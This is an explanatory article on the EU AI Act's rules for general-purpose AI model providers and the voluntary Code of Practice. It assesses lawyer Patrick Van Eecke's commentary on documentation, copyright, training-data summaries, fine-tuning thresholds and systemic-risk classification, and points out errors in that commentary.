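# Patrick Van Eecke on the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models and their Code of Practice

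## Who is Patrick Van Eecke, and which rules does he explain?

Patrick Van Eecke is a partner in the Brussels office of Cooley, a US-based law firm, and co-chairs its global cybersecurity, data and privacy practice. Since 2024 he has explained the European Union's AI Act to companies in webinars, blog posts, a trade article and comments to the press. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its Chapter V contains separate rules for companies that supply general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as large language models, which perform many different tasks well and can go into many different products. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these companies, which can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, dated 10 July 2025, as one way to comply.

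Van Eecke came to AI regulation from internet law. He earned his first law degree at KU Leuven in 1992 and a doctorate there in 2003, according to the law firm Cooley's biography of him, *About Patrick*. The Dutch-language trade outlet Computable reports that he worked for eleven years with Leuven's interdisciplinary centre for law and IT, partly on the legal status of electronic signatures, and has been a professor at the University of Antwerp since 2004. He joined DLA Piper in 2003 from Landwell, a Belgian law firm associated with PwC, according to The Global Legal Post's *Cooley hires cybersecurity team from DLA Piper in Brussels*. He was co-chair of DLA Piper's global data privacy and cybersecurity practice when he left for Cooley in September 2020. Cooley (2020) announced him as head of its European practice in the same field.

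His clients range from startups to multinationals and include telecommunications companies, internet service providers and software developers. He represented a social networking platform at the European Court of Justice in a dispute over the liability exceptions for online services, and helped more than 200 organisations prepare for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Only one of the notable cases in his biography concerns AI. It involved a European financial company that was introducing an AI-based digital assistant. For the Commission, which now enforces the GPAI rules, he led 30 lawyers in a study of cloud computing law across the member states and 35 in another on technology transfer, though neither study was about the AI Act.

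Van Eecke writes as a lawyer for companies. On his Cooley profile, he describes his work as guiding leading companies through regulation, "ensuring their businesses are as successful as possible". He therefore explains what clients want to know, which is whether a rule applies and from what date, and says little about whether it makes AI safer.

### Where he has explained the rules

His remarks on GPAI models are spread across short pieces, most of them written with colleagues, and some are more reliable sources than others.

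- In January 2024, before the Act's adoption, he recorded a short video, Cooley's *The Brussels Effect* (2024), on how companies outside Europe might have to comply.
- In July 2024 he and five colleagues (Travis LeBlanc, Enrique Gallego Capdevila, Yasmin Roland, Bartholomäus Regenhardt and David Knobel) introduced the Act in a post on the blog of Cooley. They gave GPAI models two sentences, and attached to all such models some duties that the Act imposes only on those with systemic risk, its most capable class.
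- A follow-up post for Cooley, with Gallego Capdevila and Roland, deals with which organisations the Act covers.
- Van Eecke and Regenhardt, in *Understanding the EU AI Act*, a webinar of 30 April 2025, gave the fullest account of the GPAI rules that carries his name. Regenhardt is an associate in the same team. Their slides are terse, and they describe the Code while it was still a draft.
- A post on the webinar followed on the blog of Cooley in May 2025, under both names. According to its disclaimer, AI helped to generate the text from the transcript and a lawyer reviewed it. It is decent evidence of what the two men argued and poor evidence of how either of them phrased it.
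- Van Eecke and Eastwood (2025), in *EU's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes For Cos*, wrote for the legal news service Law360 on 12 December 2025. Jack Eastwood is also a Cooley associate, and the opinions are expressly the authors' own. The subject is the Commission's proposal to amend the Act, and lawmakers later changed parts of it. The proposed deadline of 2 February 2027 for older systems to mark AI-generated content, for instance, became 2 December 2026.
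- After the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared on 24 July 2026, Van Eecke and Regenhardt summarised it in another post for Cooley. Most of it is about AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk.
- Journalists quote him from time to time. Cooley's *Europe's AI Act Gets Real* (2026) records his comment to the news outlet Axios that the Act is "a messy piece of legislation". Such quotations carry his own words, but few of them.

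Cooley's July 2025 webinar, *Understanding the EU AI Act*, Part III, is easy to credit to Van Eecke by mistake because it belongs to the same series as his April webinar and reuses many of its slides. Gallego Capdevila and Regenhardt presented it. They covered the final Code and the Commission's new guidelines on GPAI models, neither of which existed when Van Eecke spoke, so the new material in the July slides is Cooley's account rather than his.

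### Models and systems

Van Eecke and Regenhardt base their explanation on the difference between a model and a system. In the May 2025 post for Cooley, they describe GPT-4 and Mistral's model as GPAI models, the core technology. They describe ChatGPT and Le Chat as AI systems, which are applications built on those models with a user interface and specific uses. The Act makes the same distinction. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, a model is an essential component of a system but becomes a system only when further parts, such as an interface, are added.

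The two categories carry different duties, which Van Eecke and Regenhardt set out in a flowchart of the Act's transparency rules. A company with a GPAI model goes to Article 53, which covers documentation for regulators and customers, copyright and training data. A company with an AI system has to check whether the system is high-risk and whether it falls under Article 50, which contains the disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes. For example, a firm that builds a customer-service chatbot on GPT-4 is a downstream provider. It is responsible for the chatbot, while OpenAI is responsible for the documentation on GPT-4 itself.

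A company can be on both branches of the flowchart. OpenAI is, since it supplies both GPT-4 and ChatGPT. When a company puts its own model into its own system and offers that system in the EU, the model also counts as being on the market under *Recital 97*, and the duties for models apply in addition to those for systems. A narrow exception covers a model that a company uses purely internally, provided that the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The exception does not apply to models with systemic risk.

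Cooley has not always kept to the distinction. Its invitation to the July 2025 *AI Talks* webinar lists "chatbots, virtual assistants and recommendation systems" as examples of GPAI models. But chatbots and assistants are systems, and a typical recommendation engine does one narrow job. A company that relied on the invitation could easily have prepared for the wrong duties.

### Who is a provider, and where

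The duties for GPAI models fall on the provider. The April slides first describe a provider loosely, as anyone who "develops, sells or puts into service" a system or a model. Nineteen slides later, they give the narrower legal definition. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a provider of a model as one that develops it, or has someone else develop it, and then places it on the market under its own name or trademark, even if it charges nothing for it. A company that commissions a model from a contractor and releases it under its own brand is therefore a provider, even if it wrote none of the code. A shop that only resells another company's AI system is a distributor, which is a separate role in the Act.

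Placing a model on the market means first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines lists the usual ways to do this: an API (an interface through which other companies' software calls the model), a download, a cloud service, or integration into an app. A developer in California or Hangzhou that opens its API to European customers has the same duties as one in Paris, and must also appoint a representative in the EU.

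Van Eecke has stressed the Act's reach beyond Europe since the 2024 video, sometimes too broadly. In July 2024 he and his co-authors expected "almost every single organization" that develops, deploys or uses AI systems to have to comply, wherever it was. The follow-up post adds the missing condition, a link with the EU. That link differs between systems and models. A system can come under the Act because someone uses its output in the EU, even if its provider and its user are both elsewhere. A model comes under the Act when it is placed on the EU market, as the April slides correctly show.

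In April 2025, Van Eecke and Regenhardt told companies that fine-tuning someone else's model, which means training it further on new data, "may" make them providers of a new model. They gave no threshold, and the Commission had not yet settled one. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and most fine-tuning takes far less.

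### How to recognise a GPAI model

Under Article 3, a GPAI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models that are still in research, development or prototyping and have not yet been released on the market.

The April slides quote this definition with an omission that changes its meaning. In the slides, a model must be both general and trained by self-supervision on a large scale to count as a GPAI model. (Self-supervision means learning from raw data without human labels, for example by predicting the next word of a text.) The Act introduces such training with the words "including where", so it is an example rather than a requirement. *Recital 97* mentions reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as another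 possible method. The omission makes no practical difference for today's large language models, since their developers do use self-supervision, but it would matter for a general model trained another way.

None of this specifies how general a model must be to count as general-purpose. Van Eecke and Regenhardt gave the only figure then available, at least a billion parameters (the adjustable values a model learns in training). It comes from another recital, number 98, which pairs it with self-supervised training on a large amount of data.

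Eleven weeks later the Commission replaced it with a test of its own. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model should count as a GPAI model if it meets two conditions:

1. Its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that a computer performs on numbers.
2. It can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video.

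The first condition combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one figure. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

By that rule, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with 70 billion parameters after only about 240 billion. The Commission chose the threshold because it is roughly the compute developers use to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data, so the new test derives from the old billion-parameter figure. The second condition rests on the view that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason more than any other kind of output does. Image and video generators qualify because they are flexible, although the Commission concedes that their range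 is usually narrower.

The test is only indicative, and it can wrongly include or exclude a model. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech, which meets both conditions but is not a GPAI model because it does only one thing. The same is true of a model that only generates music from prompts and lyrics. A model below the threshold is still a GPAI model if it is unusually general. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them should be ready to explain why.

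In the July slides, Gallego Capdevila and Regenhardt report the new test but misexplain its unit. They spell out FLOPs as "Floating Point Operations per Second" and call it a measure of a processor's performance. The abbreviation does have that meaning in computer engineering, but in the Act a floating-point operation is a single operation, and the thresholds are totals over the whole of training. A processor that performs 10^15 operations a second needs a little over three years to reach 10^23, and a thousand such processors need about 28 hours. Either way, the resulting model is on the same side of the threshold. The same correction applies to the higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which the Act presumes systemic risk.

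### When the rules apply

Providers have had to meet the GPAI duties since 2 August 2025, except that those with models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 for those models. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties, including by fines, since 2 August 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the Act as amended in July 2026, confirms that the Digital Omnibus did not change the start date or the 2027 deadline. Van Eecke and Regenhardt told clients in their post for Cooley that the enforcement date had not changed either.

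Van Eecke's April 2025 slides give all three dates correctly, but Cooley's invitation to the July webinar said penalties would start in August 2025, which is a year too early for GPAI models. GPT-4, Van Eecke's example of a GPAI model, was released by OpenAI in 2023, so it is one of the older models that have until August 2027 to comply.

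## What does he say every provider of a general-purpose model must do?

On one slide of their April 2025 webinar, Van Eecke and Regenhardt list three duties for every provider of a GPAI model. Each provider must give technical information about the model to regulators and to the companies that build on it, put a copyright policy in place, and publish a summary of the content used for training. This is a fair summary of Article 53(1), which has four points because it lists the information for regulators and for downstream providers separately. The slide omits Article 53(3), which requires providers to cooperate with the Commission and national authorities. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the provision as of 27 July 2026, marks no changes by the Digital Omnibus, so the duties are the same as in April 2025.

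The two lawyers relied on the third draft of the Code of Practice, from March 2025, for the details. Before the final version in July, the drafters changed little on documentation but rather more on copyright.

### Documentation

Article 53 requires one set of documentation for regulators and another for downstream providers. The set for regulators covers the model's architecture, its training process and data, and the computing power and energy that went into it. *Annex XI*, which lists the contents, requires them "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so a small developer can write less than OpenAI. The set for downstream providers is more practical and, under the European Commission's *Annex XII*, includes the model's intended tasks, its licence and acceptable use policy, the tools needed to integrate it, the maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the origin of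 its training data.

According to the May 2025 post for Cooley, providers must share their documentation with both the AI Office and downstream providers. The AI Office receives its set only when it asks, and a national authority that needs the information goes through the AI Office, as the European Commission explains in its FAQ. Downstream providers should receive theirs without asking. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

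*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) introduced a Model Documentation Form, which puts all this in one place and indicates who should receive each item. Van Eecke and Regenhardt present the form as the document that a provider has to draw up and keep current. Under the final text, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories don't have to use the form, but they must document everything in it. The level of detail depends on the recipient. For example, the AI Office gets the number of parameters to at least two significant figures, while national authorities and downstream providers get only a range, such as 50 to 100 billion. Annex XII asks for the "number of parameters" without mentioning ranges, so the form gives downstream providers slightly less detail than the law's wording suggests.

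According to the slides, providers must keep previous versions of the form for ten years, but the slides don't give a starting point. Under the final Code, the ten years start when the model is placed on the market, rather than when it is withdrawn, as in the draft. If a company releases a model in 2026 and withdraws it in 2030, the obligation therefore ends in 2036 instead of 2040.

Van Eecke and Regenhardt also mention a public contact point through which the AI Office and downstream providers can request information. The draft Code only asked signatories to act "in a timely manner". Under the final Code, they have at most 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, to supply additional information that a downstream provider needs to understand the model or comply with the Act. The slides are right that publishing any of the documentation remains optional.

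Authorities must keep the information they receive confidential under Article 78. Article 53 also protects trade secrets in the documentation for downstream providers, although that documentation must still contain the Annex XII minimum. The final form is less clear about downstream providers than the draft was, because its notice on Article 78 mentions only information for authorities, whereas the draft's notice also covered information for downstream providers. The Code's measure on sharing still applies the Article 78 safeguards to information for downstream providers, but a provider that wants certainty can put confidentiality terms in its contracts.

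#### The open-source exemption

The transparency slide ends with an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. Article 53(2) contains this exemption, but not every model called "open-source" qualifies. Anyone must be free to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it.

The European Commission (2025) interprets these conditions strictly in its guidelines, so some models whose weights anyone can download will not qualify for the exemption. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. The exemption also does not apply if the developer makes money from access to the model, for instance by hosting it only on a website with paid advertising. Developers may still offer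 optional paid support and place proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

Developers that qualify are exempt from both sets of documentation and, if they are outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, because publishing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal what data went into it. Van Eecke and Regenhardt do not mention this limit on the exemption, and an open-source developer could conclude from their slides that it has no duties.

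#### A shared duty

Van Eecke and Regenhardt describe transparency as "a shared responsibility" in their May 2025 post. The model provider informs the system provider, which then tells users what the AI can and cannot do. They compare this last step to GDPR privacy notices, in which companies explain how they use people's personal data.

The European Commission's *Recital 101* clearly supports the first step, explaining that downstream providers need to understand a model well to integrate it and to meet their own legal obligations. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on GPT-4 would struggle to describe the tool's weaknesses if OpenAI has not told it about the model's weaknesses.

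The comparison with privacy notices is weaker. Under the GDPR, nearly every organisation that collects personal data must give people a notice, but the AI Act has no equivalent duty for all AI systems. The flowchart in the April slides gives the result "No transparency rules needed" for a system that is neither high-risk nor covered by Article 50. Where Article 50 applies, users mostly learn that they are dealing with an AI or looking at AI-generated content. Only high-risk systems must come with information on their capabilities and limitations, and this information goes to the organisation using the system, which is often not the person the system affects.

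### Copyright

EU law allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content, unless the rightsholder has opted out. This exception, in Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, matters to developers because they train models on enormous numbers of web pages without individual licences. Szpunar (2026) argued in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that training involves reproducing protected works, so a developer would need either permission or an exception. The opinion was written for the EU's Court of Justice in a case about Google's Gemini chatbot and is not binding. Szpunar also considered the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible in that case, so the Court may not settle them.

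Article 53(1)(c) leaves copyright law unchanged but requires providers to have a policy for complying with it, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs. According to the May 2025 post, the Code's copyright part was expected to focus on "ensuring web-crawled data does not infringe on intellectual property rights". No policy can ensure that, and under the final chapter a signatory remains responsible for checking its practices against each member state's copyright law and may be liable if it does not.

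Van Eecke and Regenhardt's copyright slide follows the six measures that Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025) proposed in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Five of them remain in the final Code.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | One document; a public summary is encouraged | One document; a public summary is encouraged |
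| Paywalls and piracy sites | No circumvention of paywalls; reasonable efforts to avoid officially recognised piracy domains | No circumvention of paywalls; no crawling of officially recognised piracy sites |
| Opt-outs | Follow robots.txt; best efforts to respect other suitable machine-readable signals | Follow robots.txt; respect other suitable machine-readable signals |
| Content crawled by others | Reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawler followed robots.txt | No measure |
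| Infringing output | Reasonable efforts against memorisation that leads to repeated infringement; ban on infringing uses | Technical safeguards against infringing output; ban on infringing uses |
| Complaints | Contact point and complaints procedure | The same, plus a commitment to act diligently and within a reasonable time |

The slide lists "make publicly available a summary of the copyright policy" as a requirement for providers, but the draft only encouraged signatories to publish a summary, and the final chapter does the same in almost identical words.

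The measure that was dropped covered content that a signatory had obtained without crawling it, such as a dataset bought from a data broker. Van Eecke and Regenhardt told companies to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the original crawler had obeyed robots.txt, the file in which a website tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. That was accurate in April, although the draft did not ask signatories to check individual works. The final chapter contains no such commitment, but it adds that copyright law, including the rules on opt-outs, still applies to content scraped by third parties. A company that trains on someone else's dataset therefore still faces the legal risk. Asking the supplier how it collected the data is still sensible, partly because the template for the training-data summary includes a question about it.

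The slide's wording on piracy sites is broader than either version of the Code. Under that wording, providers must exclude "business models that provide copyright-infringing materials", which would leave them to judge which sites those are. In both versions, the test is whether a court or public authority in the EU or the wider European Economic Area has recognised the site as an infringer. The Code provides for a public EU page linking to the official lists of such sites. In exchange for this relatively clear test, the final chapter drops the qualification "reasonable efforts".

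The commitment on opt-outs also became firmer, since signatories must now comply with suitable signals rather than use their best efforts to do so. But apart from robots.txt, a signal counts only if a standards organisation has adopted it, or if it is state of the art, technically workable, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed in talks at EU level. The chapter does not affect a rightsholder's right to opt out by other appropriate means, so a crawler could comply with every signal in the Code and still ignore a legally valid opt-out. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief with funding from Meta, defends the opt-out system but argues that it needs clear criteria for a valid reservation, which in practice means standardised, machine-readable ones. Rightsholders would also benefit from that if the standard is easy for small publishers to use.

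Van Eecke and Regenhardt mention only one measure against infringing output, a contractual ban on infringing uses by downstream providers. Even the draft also required reasonable efforts to stop a model from memorising protected works to the point of repeatedly reproducing them. COMMUNIA (2025) reports that the chair reconsidered this wording because "memorisation" is a technical term with no legal definition. The final chapter instead requires appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against output that reproduces protected training content in an infringing manner, and no longer mentions repetition. The draft exempted open-source developers from the contractual ban, but they must now warn users in the documentation that infringing uses are prohibited. A provider that relied on the slide and only amended its terms of use would not meet the Code's requirements.

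### The training-data summary

Van Eecke and Regenhardt give the public summary of training content one line, which repeats the Act's requirement that it be "sufficiently detailed". They could not say much more because the European Commission had not yet published its template for the summary. Another of their slides lists training-data summaries among the things for which the Code offers practical tools, but the final Code does not cover them. The template is the only guidance on the summary, and the Commission says in its FAQ that providers must use it whether or not they sign the Code.

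The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), dated 24 July, covers data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning. The provider first identifies the model and gives the approximate amount of each type of data. The ranges are very wide: for text, they are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. It then describes its sources, in a level of detail that varies with the type of source:

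- **Public datasets:** The provider names and links to each large one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images.
- **Licensed data:** It states only whether it has commercial licences with rightsholders and for what types of content, since those rightsholders already know about the deal.
- **Other private datasets:** It names the main ones if they are publicly known, and otherwise describes them in general terms.
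- **Scraped websites:** It names its crawlers, explains how they behave and when they collected data, and lists the most important domains.
- **User data and synthetic data:** It discloses which of its services supplied user data for training, and which AI models generated synthetic data.

Finally, the provider explains how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. It must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the EU market. If it trains the model further on new data, it updates the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. For models from before August 2025, a provider may leave gaps where information is unavailable or disproportionately hard to retrieve, but must identify and justify them.

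The most specific part of the summary is the list of domains. A provider ranks the domains by how much content it took from each and lists the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If a large developer scraped 500,000 domains, it would have to list 50,000, while a small one would have to list 1,000. The rule covers only what the provider scraped itself or had others scrape on its behalf. A provider that used a ready-made public collection of web pages, such as a Common Crawl snapshot, reports the collection as a dataset and does not list its domains.

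Rightsholders and developers disagree about how much of this the public should see. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025) reports that, before the template appeared, rightsholders called for one that would let them enforce their rights effectively, and for a formal role in drafting it. The Commission consulted both sides but did not require a list of individual works, which it thought would go beyond a "summary". It also let developers keep the exact mix of their data secret. For domains not on the list, the Commission only recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they used content from a particular site.

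This leaves small rightsholders with little. A large newspaper will probably find its domain on the list, though not which of its articles a developer used. A novelist's personal website will probably not be there, so the novelist has to rely on the developer's goodwill or a court order. Biga's argument for accepting this is that the training stage may not be the best place to protect creators, because giving them more control over training data means less access for developers, and copyright still applies to what a finished model produces. But that does nothing for an author whose work was used to train a model and never appears recognisably in its output. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) instead proposes a collective payment scheme, on the grounds that individual licences cannot cover most of the content used in training. Under such a scheme, authors might have less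 need to prove that a developer had used a particular work.

### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Most companies that attended the April webinar probably do not train large models from scratch, so their more pressing question was whether fine-tuning a model would make these duties apply to them. Van Eecke and Regenhardt explained that even if it did, the duties would be limited to the modification. A company could, for example, add information about its changes to the existing technical documentation. This advice was sound and follows a recital of the Act.

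Whether a company becomes a provider at all depends mainly on the one-third threshold in the guidelines of the European Commission, which serves as an indicator of a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Suppose that a developer trained a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and a software company fine-tunes it with 3 × 10^22:

share of original compute = (3 × 10^22) ÷ (6 × 10^24) = 0.5%

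one-third line = (6 × 10^24) ÷ 3 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

The company would have to use about 67 times as much compute to reach the threshold. The Commission expects more companies to cross it as they use more compute to modify models.

The calculation depends on the original model's training compute, which the company may not know. Annex XII does not list it among the information a downstream provider must receive. If the company cannot estimate it either, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for an original model without systemic risk, and a third of 10^25 for one with systemic risk. The company in the example would be just below the lower threshold. With 4 × 10^22 FLOP it would count as a provider, even though that is less than 1% of the original compute. It is therefore worth asking the original developer for the figure, or estimating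 it from the model's size and training data.

A company that crosses the threshold must document its own changes, and its copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data it used for them. The summary must also name the original model. If that model has systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company takes on the additional duties for such models. Below the threshold, a company has no duties under Article 53, but Van Eecke and Regenhardt rightly pointed out that the rules for AI systems still apply. For example, if the company turns its fine-tuned model into a customer-service chatbot, it must make sure customers know they are talking to an AI.

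## What does he say the Code of Practice achieves, and what is added for models with systemic risk?

On their April 2025 slides, Van Eecke and Regenhardt call the voluntary Code of Practice a "bridge" between the goals of the AI Act and the practical needs of developers. A provider can demonstrate compliance by following the code, and the AI Office may take this into account when it monitors the provider or sets a fine. But the provider gets no presumption of conformity, which would require the authorities to assume that it complies with the law unless they can show otherwise.

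The two lawyers make only cautious claims about the Code's benefits. They say following it can show good faith, "potentially reducing the risk of enforcement or penalties". According to the May 2025 post for Cooley, signing "may help demonstrate compliance". The law supports this caution, though on one point it is slightly more favourable to signatories than the lawyers suggest.

### Legal effect

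Under Article 53(4), providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears, but only the standard brings a presumption of conformity. The same rule applies to the extra duties for models with systemic risk, according to *Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit. In the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A recital in the EU's Digital Omnibus of July 2026 confirms that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity" (Council of the European Union, 2026).

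Suppose the AI Office doubts that a provider has tested its model properly. If the provider had followed a harmonised standard on testing, the AI Office would have to presume the tests were sufficient unless it found evidence otherwise. A provider that followed the Code can present its measures as evidence, but the AI Office doesn't have to presume that its tests were sufficient.

Van Eecke and Regenhardt understate the Code's effect on fines. They write that the AI Office "may" consider adherence, but under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the provision on fines for GPAI providers, the Commission "shall" take commitments in a code into account. The article doesn't specify how much these commitments should reduce a fine, or whether breaking one could increase it. A fine for breaching the Act also requires intent or negligence, so a provider that followed the Code carefully could argue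 that it was not negligent. Breaking a commitment in the Code is not a listed ground for a fine, so the Commission would have to find that the provider had infringed the Act or failed to comply with a Commission request.

Signing has a drawback that the slides don't mention. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56*, the provision on codes of practice, the AI Office must aim to have participants report regularly on how they carry out their commitments. The AI Office also monitors adherence under Article 89, according to the institute's overview of enforcement. Signing therefore gives the AI Office a much more detailed checklist for supervising a signatory than the Act does.

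The Code has this status because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found it adequate. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the finding to 1 August 2025, the day before the GPAI duties began to apply. The finding concerns the Code's text and doesn't certify that any company complies. The text contains twelve commitments, which cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Digital Policy Alert notes that the Code remains subject to monitoring and possible adaptation, so the finding is provisional. If the Code had been late or inadequate, the Commission could have imposed common rules instead.

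Until 2026 the Commission could also have approved the Code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would have given it general validity in the EU. The Digital Omnibus removed this option on the grounds that a text with such limited legal effect didn't need it. Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code, which could have left signatories unsure whether theirs qualified, but under the recital providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

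### Harmonised standards and other ways to comply

In their July 2025 slides, Van Eecke's colleagues Gallego Capdevila and Regenhardt describe the Code as a temporary tool until harmonised standards are ready. These are technical standards that a European standardisation body adopts at the Commission's request. Soder and Prović (2025) explain in the policy brief *From Code to Compliance* that the EU needed a temporary tool because standardisation bodies can take years, which was too slow for the GPAI duties. If the standards are late, the Commission may issue common specifications of its own. A finished standard would help only with the duties it covers, so a provider that followed a standard on model evaluation would still have to prove separately that its copyright policy was sufficient.

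A provider that neither follows the Code nor complies with a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Act doesn't define these means. Gallego Capdevila and Regenhardt list a gap analysis and reporting over the model's lifecycle as examples of the documentation involved. A gap analysis compares a provider's own measures with those in the Code, so even a company that rejects the Code may still measure itself against it. They also tell clients to expect stricter oversight if they don't sign. Soder and Prović write only that such providers "may face greater regulatory scrutiny", but they too expect the Code to be the practical choice for most providers.

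The European Commission promotes signing the Code more strongly than Van Eecke does. It says signing offers less administrative work and more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance. The reduction in work is plausible, because a signatory doesn't have to design its own proof of compliance. The legal certainty is only relative, since a signatory can still turn out to have infringed the Act.

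### Drafting and delay

Article 56 tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating codes of practice, but not with writing them. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting in four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt with how to assess systemic risk, reduce it by technical means, and govern it within a company. The April slides put the number of participants at nearly 1,000. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), its press release on the final version, gives a figure of over 1,000, while Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a legal commentary, gives more than 1,400. Participants included model developers, small companies, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups.

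The experts published three drafts before the final text. According to Van Eecke and Regenhardt, the first contained principles and high-level commitments, the second more detailed commitments on risk management and incidents, and the third the Model Documentation Form and specific measures for systemic risk. Their slide wrongly dates the first draft to November 2023, a year too early, and the second to February 2024, almost a year too early. In November 2023 the Act was not yet law, and the Commission had not set up the AI Office. Comments on the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* were due by 28 November, and an article published the following day by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Releases First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), confirms that the year was 2024. Comments on the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025)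 were due on 15 January 2025. Cooley's July slides repeat both wrong dates.

The Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, two days after Van Eecke's webinar, but the final version came out on 10 July. The May post for Cooley attributes the delay to industry resistance, "particularly from major US tech firms", and to pressure from the US administration, but gives no source. When the Code came out, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, did report that companies had objected to the EU's digital rules as too burdensome.

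The timetable was also very tight. The chairs wrote in the second draft that they had had little time after receiving comments on the first, so they had concentrated on clarifications and essential details. For the third, Peukert, Castets-Renard and their fellow chairs accepted comments until 30 March, which left less than five weeks to consider the views of over 1,000 participants and finish the text. A delay was likely even without pressure from Washington. The two explanations are compatible, since objections from large companies also take time to answer, but the post mentions only the political one.

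### Who signed

As of September 2026, the European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the US, Cohere from Canada, and Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Mistral AI from Europe. Several signatories are much smaller, such as the French developer Pleias. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and none of the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, is on the list.

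Van Eecke explained the Code's legal effect before companies could sign the final version, but his reading applies easily to their choices. Google signed, so it can present its adherence to the Code as evidence of compliance, but the signature will not protect it from a fine if the AI Office finds that its risk assessments fall short of Article 55. Google also belongs to the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which works on applying the Code consistently. Meta, which did not sign, has the same legal duties as Google but has to put together its own proof of compliance, and if it is fined, it will have no commitments under the Code for the Commission to consider.

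xAI can rely on the Code for its safety duties, but has to show by other adequate means that it complies on transparency and copyright. Article 56 provides for partial adherence only in the opposite case, where a provider without a systemic-risk model limits itself to the Article 53 duties. The Commission still accepted xAI's signature.

### Which models have systemic risk

Van Eecke has published very little on GPAI models with systemic risk. The May 2025 post has one line about "additional safeguards" for models that could have a significant impact on society, and the April slides only name the category. An overview slide repeats the mistake of the July 2024 post by listing risk management, incident monitoring and model evaluation as requirements for all GPAI models. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists these duties only for models with systemic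 risk. A company that relied on the slide could therefore spend money on an incident-reporting process that the Act doesn't require for its small language model.

Cooley's July slides, by Gallego Capdevila and Regenhardt, give the fuller account. They repeat the faulty overview but also explain the classification rules correctly. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and significantly affects the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on matters such as public health, security or fundamental rights. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

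Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act starts with the amount of computation used in training. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, which covers classification, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. This is 100 times the Commission's indicative threshold for a GPAI model. By the earlier rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters would pass the 10^25 threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens of text.

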